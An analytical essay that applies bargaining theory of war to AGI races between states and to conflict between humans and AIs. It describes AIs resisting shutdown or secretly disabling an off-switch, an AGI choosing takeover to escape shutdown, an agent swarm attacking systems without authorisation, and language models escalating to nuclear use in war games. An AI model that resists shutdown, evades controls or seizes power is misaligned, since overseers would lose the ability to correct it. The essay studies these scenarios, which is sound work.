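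Some American analysts have discussed the more familiar case, a strike on a rival that is about to reach AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project, according to CNAS's summary. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, described the report as suggesting strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI first, and noted that the idea was widely criticized as reckless. Chinese planners can read such proposals, even though they aren't government policy.

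### Would rivals see the shift coming?

In the simplest version of Powell's model, both sides know how fast power is shifting. With AI, a government might not notice the shift, not believe in it, or expect one that never happens.

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has dealt with it before, which would make preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine a state risking war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they think governments might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

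The same article gives some evidence that disbelief is fading in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. What China's leaders believe is less clear. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American progress closely, because American AI projects probably can't keep out its capable intelligence services. But IAPS also says that more of China's influential figures doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. A state that can see its rival's progress but doesn't think it matters has no reason to attack to stop it.

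Uncertainty can also make war more likely. Governments can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to measure, so two governments could disagree about who would win. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Powell's results suggest that a faster race could shorten the uncertainty but also makes power shift more in each period. Karl Mueller warns in his chapter that leaders may attack because they fear a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

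Clark observes that, if RAND's analysis is right, anyone who convinces leaders that AI will be immensely powerful also makes them more likely to attack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that participants in RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI called for a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage. This is only modest evidence about what real governments would do, because people in an exercise don't face the consequences of the policies they recommend.

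### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models can show the same kind of reasoning when they play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash command rival nuclear powers in 21 games. One power had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The two sides moved at the same time, and their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

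Nine of the games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Payne reports that one model was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline, and that another was willing to strike first when it saw itself as vulnerable. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

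The models were responding to a shrinking opportunity to act, much as Powell's declining side does. But the scenarios told them the opportunity was shrinking, through hard deadlines in some games and fear of a first strike in others. The games therefore show how the models behaved when given a reason to act early. They can't show whether a model would infer such a reason from ambiguous intelligence reports. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, which probably made compromise less attractive than it would be in a real dispute. The models' strong response to deadlines still matters because defense ministries are exploring the use of such systems as advisers.

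### How quickly does better AI become military power?

A high score on AI tests doesn't by itself give a state military power. The Cipher Brief argues that a small lead over China means little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into a battlefield advantage. CNAS argues more generally that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance." A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases the conversion might not work at all.

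Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. New discoveries would still need validation, and factories would still have to make the products. If he is right, no single step would give one state complete dominance.

In the model's terms, Mazarr expects Δ to be small. But a slow shift can cause war if it goes far enough. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 1 over ten years, by 0.07 a year. With δ at 0.9 and costs of 0.05 a side, war is still just worthwhile for the declining side, even though a single jump would have to be 0.14, twice the size of each step, to make it so. With costs of 0.1 a side, war is not worthwhile. So it isn't enough for Mazarr to show that progress will be gradual. His stronger point is that the advantage will be uneven and incomplete, which would limit the total shift as well as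 its speed.

The delays might also get shorter. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI could speed up AI research, including the design and production of chips, and then technology in general. But new military technology would still have to be procured and produced before it changed who would win a war.

### Could the leading state make restraint credible?

In Powell's simplest model, the rising side always takes what its new strength allows. Patell and Guest consider a leader that might not want to. Its rival doesn't know whether it is restrained or aggressive, so part of the problem is private information, and a convincing signal of restraint could help. But an aggressive leader also wants to avoid a preventive war, so it has a strong reason to imitate a restrained one.

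A leading state can't prove its good faith by spending money up front, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being left alone and will spend as much as a restrained one. A public promise works only if the penalty for breaking it would be at least as large as what the state could gain by dominating its rivals. Ordinary damage to its reputation is probably too small a penalty. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments will have little leverage over a country that has become stronger than they are.

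A larger penalty would have to be material. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host may seize or destroy them if the United States attacks. But nobody knows how large a loss would be enough to deter an attack, since sums that look enormous today could be trivial to a country with superintelligence. Such a country might also be able to take the chips back by force.

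Alternatively, the United States could try to make trampling impossible. It could build AI systems that refuse to help with it, or weapons that work only in response to an attack. Rivals would need proof that these limits were real and that no unrestricted systems existed elsewhere. But developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Even a system that did refuse might help build a successor that didn't, or invent something that seems harmless but that the military could turn into a weapon.

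Patell and Guest also suggest measures that need no new technology. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. They expect each measure to be weak on its own. Some could backfire, because special rules for AI weapons would be a sign that such weapons were on the way.

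Even a sincere commitment may not last, since governments change and power may change the people who hold it. In one model, the rival refrains from war only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the rival would lose 30 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will tolerate a risk of up to 30%.

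Because of the same threshold, partial reassurance can still help. Suppose the rival thinks there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get one if it is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it for trampling. The overall risk is about 34%, which is above the threshold, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy and new laws reduce the chance of trampling from 60% to 50%, the overall risk falls to 28%, which is below the threshold, and the rival waits. Patell and Guest are therefore much more hopeful about rivals with doubts like these than about a rival that is sure it will face an aggressive and dominant United States.

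They add that restraint may need to last only until other countries catch up. But a leading country that expects to lose its advantage has a motive to use it before then, and Burdette and Demelash found that situation more dangerous.

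## Whether AIs and humans could keep a bargain as AI grows stronger

Advanced AI could also become a party to a conflict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AIs that have goals conflicting with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. AIs keep improving, so humans are the declining side. Goldstein takes the model from Fearon and from Powell's later articles on commitment problems, not from *In the Shadow of Power*.

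Goldstein measures the damage from war as the share of the pot it destroys. If war destroys 20% and each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each. Any division that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than fighting. (Goldstein's paper gives the upper end of the range as the AIs' payoff from war, but it should be 1 minus that payoff.) The range is 0.2 wide whatever the odds, as long as both sides agree on them.

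They might not agree, because nobody can translate an AI's test scores into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from. Goldstein adds that many people may refuse to believe AIs could be anything but obedient, and so may think humans are certain to win. But in this example, only a large disagreement would eliminate the range. The two sides' estimates of their own chances would have to add up to more than 125%, as they would if humans put their chance at 90% and the AIs put theirs at 50%.

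Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. States spare each other's cities and civilians partly because each has its own to lose. AIs may have neither, and their data centers may be inside human cities. These differences could make a war escalate once it has begun. Goldstein's argument for how one could begin, even between fully informed sides, is Powell's argument about shifting power.

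### A two-round example

Suppose humans and AIs divide a pot worth 1 today and another worth 1 later, and value both pots equally. A war today would destroy 20% of each and give the winner the rest. Humans have a 0.9 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.1 chance later.

Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to humans. If they wait, they can get at most the whole pot today, which is worth 1. Later, the AIs could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting, so humans could keep at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, so they attack.

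If humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.5, the AIs could get 0.4 by fighting later, and peace can be worth as much as 1.6 to humans. The dividing line is a later chance of winning of 0.3 for humans.

A war today is worth only 0.16 to the AIs, so they would be willing to promise humans 1.6 of the two pots and keep 0.4. But humans can't collect more than 1 today, and they can't trust the AIs to hand over the rest later.

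### Is AI gaining power that fast?

Two of Goldstein's three reasons to expect large or sudden shifts of power concern how language models improve. One is that they improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but this is better evidence for steady growth than for sudden jumps. The other is that larger models have abruptly begun to pass tests that smaller ones failed. But if nobody can convert test scores into odds of victory, as Goldstein himself says, a jump in scores is weak evidence of a jump in power.

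The third reason, that AI can speed up AI research, has become much stronger since he wrote. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly program. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Some of the new abilities have obvious military uses. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the model Mythos, which Anthropic judged in April 2026 to be too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly.

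Faster progress in AI does not necessarily reduce humans' power, however. People own the data centers, and they can use AIs to defend themselves against other AIs. If the AIs on the human side improve as quickly as the hostile ones, humans' chance of winning may hardly change. But that chance could collapse if the same training flaw turns most of the AIs on their side against them at once. The size of the shift in power therefore depends on how many capable AIs people can trust, as well as on how capable AI becomes.

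### Bargaining over the off-switch

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being turned off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards, and a reason to become more capable. Humans have reasons to insist on an off-switch and to forbid self-improvement. Goldstein thinks deals on these questions would be unusually hard to reach because the two sides would be dividing power itself, and letting AIs improve themselves even a little would shift some power to them.

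That doesn't always prevent a deal. In Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, two sides can stay at peace while power shifts between them, if each transfer is small enough. Humans could let an AI improve itself in small steps, provided that one improvement didn't lead straight to the next. An off-switch is harder to divide because it either works or doesn't, although it could cover only some data centers.

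An off-switch could even prevent the war in the two-round example. Suppose the AIs accept one that keeps humans' later chance of winning at 0.5 instead of 0.1. Peace can then be worth 1.6 to humans, so they don't attack. The AIs should accept the switch because they can still get at least 0.4, compared with 0.16 from a war today. But afterwards, the AIs would do better still by secretly disabling it. Humans would have to be able to check that it still worked, which would be difficult with AIs that are good at finding security flaws.

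The AIs also need some protection from the switch. If humans can use it at no cost, nothing stops them from taking everything later.

### Who would keep the deal?

A government can sign a treaty and order its army to obey it. AIs might have no government, but Goldstein suggests ways they could come to act together, such as online polls, shared digital money, and cyberattacks on members that break the rules. He also says a war wouldn't require an AI government, since loosely organized AIs could fight something like a civil war. He thinks the structure of the game matters more than how the AIs are organized.

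This is plausible for fighting but much less so for bargaining. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The swarm did little damage. The incident showed that AIs can act together without a government, but not that they can make a promise on behalf of other AIs and enforce it.

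Salib and Goldstein argue that many copies of one system could count as a single actor if they share goals and can coordinate. Such copies might keep a deal among themselves. But developers replace their models often, and a successor with different goals would have no particular reason to honor what an earlier model agreed to. Goldstein himself suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they find it harder to combine against people, but this would make the problem worse by leaving humans with nobody to negotiate with.

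Humans aren't a single player either. A company that shuts down an AI that resists gets the benefit, while the AI's retaliation could harm everyone.

### Humans build the rising side

A declining state usually can't decide how fast its rival grows, but humans decide how much computing power to give AIs and whether to train stronger ones at all. In the two-round example, if humans kept their chance of winning at 0.9, peace could be worth as much as 1.84 to them, more than the 1.44 they expect from war. If humanity acted as one player and had nothing to gain from stronger AIs, it would not build them.

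Competition makes this choice harder. A developer that holds back may lose customers to its rivals, and it bears only a small part of the risk it creates by going ahead. Amodei wants companies and governments to agree on limits so that no company loses its commercial position by slowing down, and notes that some agreements would need government support to be legal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is itself racing and that this leads others to race.

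Individual companies can still choose to slow down, but they can't achieve much alone. Anthropic delayed a large training run by six weeks while continuing its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

### When war costs the stronger side nothing

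Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than humanity, a case he compares to people stepping on anthills. The bargaining model does not apply there because the stronger side's losses from conflict approach zero as the gap in power widens.

AIs that are certain to win and lose nothing by fighting can take everything in dispute because, like a state that could fight without losses, they would save nothing by settling. Humans might suffer enormously, but their losses give the AIs no reason to stop unless the AIs care about people or need something from them.

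Even if nobody could bargain with such AIs, they matter to the argument because people may foresee them. If humans expect to face them later, peace is worth at most 1 to humans, and fighting now is worth 1.44. Expecting the later war to destroy nothing gives humans more reason to attack now, even if they would keep some chance of winning later. They should then attack if that chance is going to fall below 0.44, rather than 0.3.

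While AIs are weak, attacking them could mean deleting a product rather than fighting a war. In the example, deletion would be worth 1.8 to humans if it destroyed nothing of value, and they should do it even if their chance of winning would otherwise fall only to 0.7. The bargaining model therefore suggests that the conflict could begin with a company deleting an AI it no longer trusts.

### Conflict from mutual fear

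Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives conflict without any shift in power. In the model, an AGI earns the same reward in every period until humans shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability. The AGI can take over at any time. Takeover has a cost, but it always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

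In one of Saklakov's examples, the AGI has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% risk of shutdown each period. Cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward to it. Taking over is worth 99 periods' reward minus what it loses in the takeover, so the AGI takes over if it would lose less than about 49. Humans who understand this try to shut it down first, so peace is stable only if the AGI would be worse off fighting.

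The result depends heavily on the assumption that takeovers always succeed. If a takeover had only a one-in-two chance of success and failure meant shutdown, it would be worth less than 50 to the AGI even at no cost, so the AGI would cooperate.

Saklakov also leaves no room for a bargain, because the analysis treats the risk of shutdown as fixed. If the AGI would lose ten periods' worth of reward by taking over, it would rather cooperate as long as the risk of shutdown stays below about 1 in 800 per period. Humans could promise to keep the risk that low but later change their minds. So this conflict also has a commitment problem, though it is the humans' promise that is in doubt, rather than the AIs' promise as in Goldstein's argument.

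### Slowing AI down

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving AIs. Amodei made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for a law requiring developers to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei wants to stop AIs from building their own successors without human involvement, but he opposes a general pause and doesn't argue from Powell's model. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

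Lifland estimates a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He supports the wait but wants a longer one. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and probably require a deal with China.

A delay can sometimes prevent war in the bargaining model. Add a third pot to the example, so that war today is worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 to humans. If their chance of winning drops to 0.1 in the second round and stays there, peace is worth at most 1.56, and they attack. If it drops to 0.5 in the second round and 0.1 in the third, peace can be worth 2.2, just enough to prevent war. But if a fourth round follows with the chance still at 0.1, war today is worth 2.88 and peace at most 2.56, so humans attack even though the decline is gradual.

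Slowing down therefore keeps the peace only for a while, unless people use the time to change the outcome of the shift. They could do this by learning to build AIs that they can trust, or by setting a lasting limit on AI's power. For the AIs, such a limit is the same ban on self-improvement that was hard to agree on in the first place.

### Measuring AI better

Better tests, war games and methods for seeing how AIs reach their decisions would reduce disagreement about who would win, but they would not remove the commitment problem. Accurate forecasts might make humans more tempted to attack early, because they would be surer that their power would decline.

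Measurement helps more if it shows what AIs intend as well as what they can do. If people could tell that an AI had no wish to fight them, they would have no reason to attack it. If inspectors could catch cheating early, people could also make deals with AIs that they now can't, such as one over an off-switch. Amodei wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would be a start.

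### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack.

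They cite Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* for the practice of treating many actors as one player. But the conflict in their game comes from the reward for striking first, not from a shift in power. Each side could get 5,000 by striking first, but peace produces only 6,000 for them to share.

A right not to be shut down doesn't reliably solve this. It might raise obedient AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500 and leave humans with 3,500, which would be enough to prevent an attack. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, the AIs would need at least 1,000 to obey, humans would need at least 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, and there wouldn't be enough for both. Salib and Goldstein add that humans would have trouble committing to such a right, especially if they expected AIs to grow stronger and so had a reason to attack early.

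A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, because a breach might leave nobody able to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many ordinary trades, each small enough for a court to enforce. For example, AIs might sell a cure for a disease in return for computing time. As the gains from trade add up, peace becomes worth more than victory. Owning property also gives AIs something courts can take away, so legal penalties could begin to deter them.

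Trade weakens the motive for preventive war. In the two-round example, if the AIs' work makes the later pot worth 2 instead of 1, humans can keep as much as 0.56 from it. Peace can then be worth 1.56 to them, which is more than they would get by attacking. But this works only while humans have enough power to keep a share. If the AIs could take everything without losing anything themselves, a larger pot wouldn't help. Trust also matters. In Salib and Goldstein's first game, raising the payoff from peace above 5,000 makes peace stable, but a side that expects an attack should still attack.

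Salib and Goldstein reply that humans may stay useful for a long time. Even if AIs become better at every task, their time may be so valuable that they would rather pay people to do some of the work. This is a good reason to think AIs could gain from trading with people, but it doesn't show that they would gain more from trade than from taking the land and energy that people use.

Courts can make humans' promises to AIs more credible, and they can hold AIs to their own promises while people have the power to enforce a judgment. Powell's problem concerns what the rising side, here the AIs, will do once people no longer have that power. Peace would then depend on whether AIs still found people worth trading with.

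Goldstein also considers making AIs citizens of existing democracies, or founding a democratic state for them, because democracies rarely fight each other, though all the evidence for this comes from human states. Votes would be a new kind of power to bargain over, since AIs that can copy themselves could soon outnumber all other voters. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for keeping the peace.
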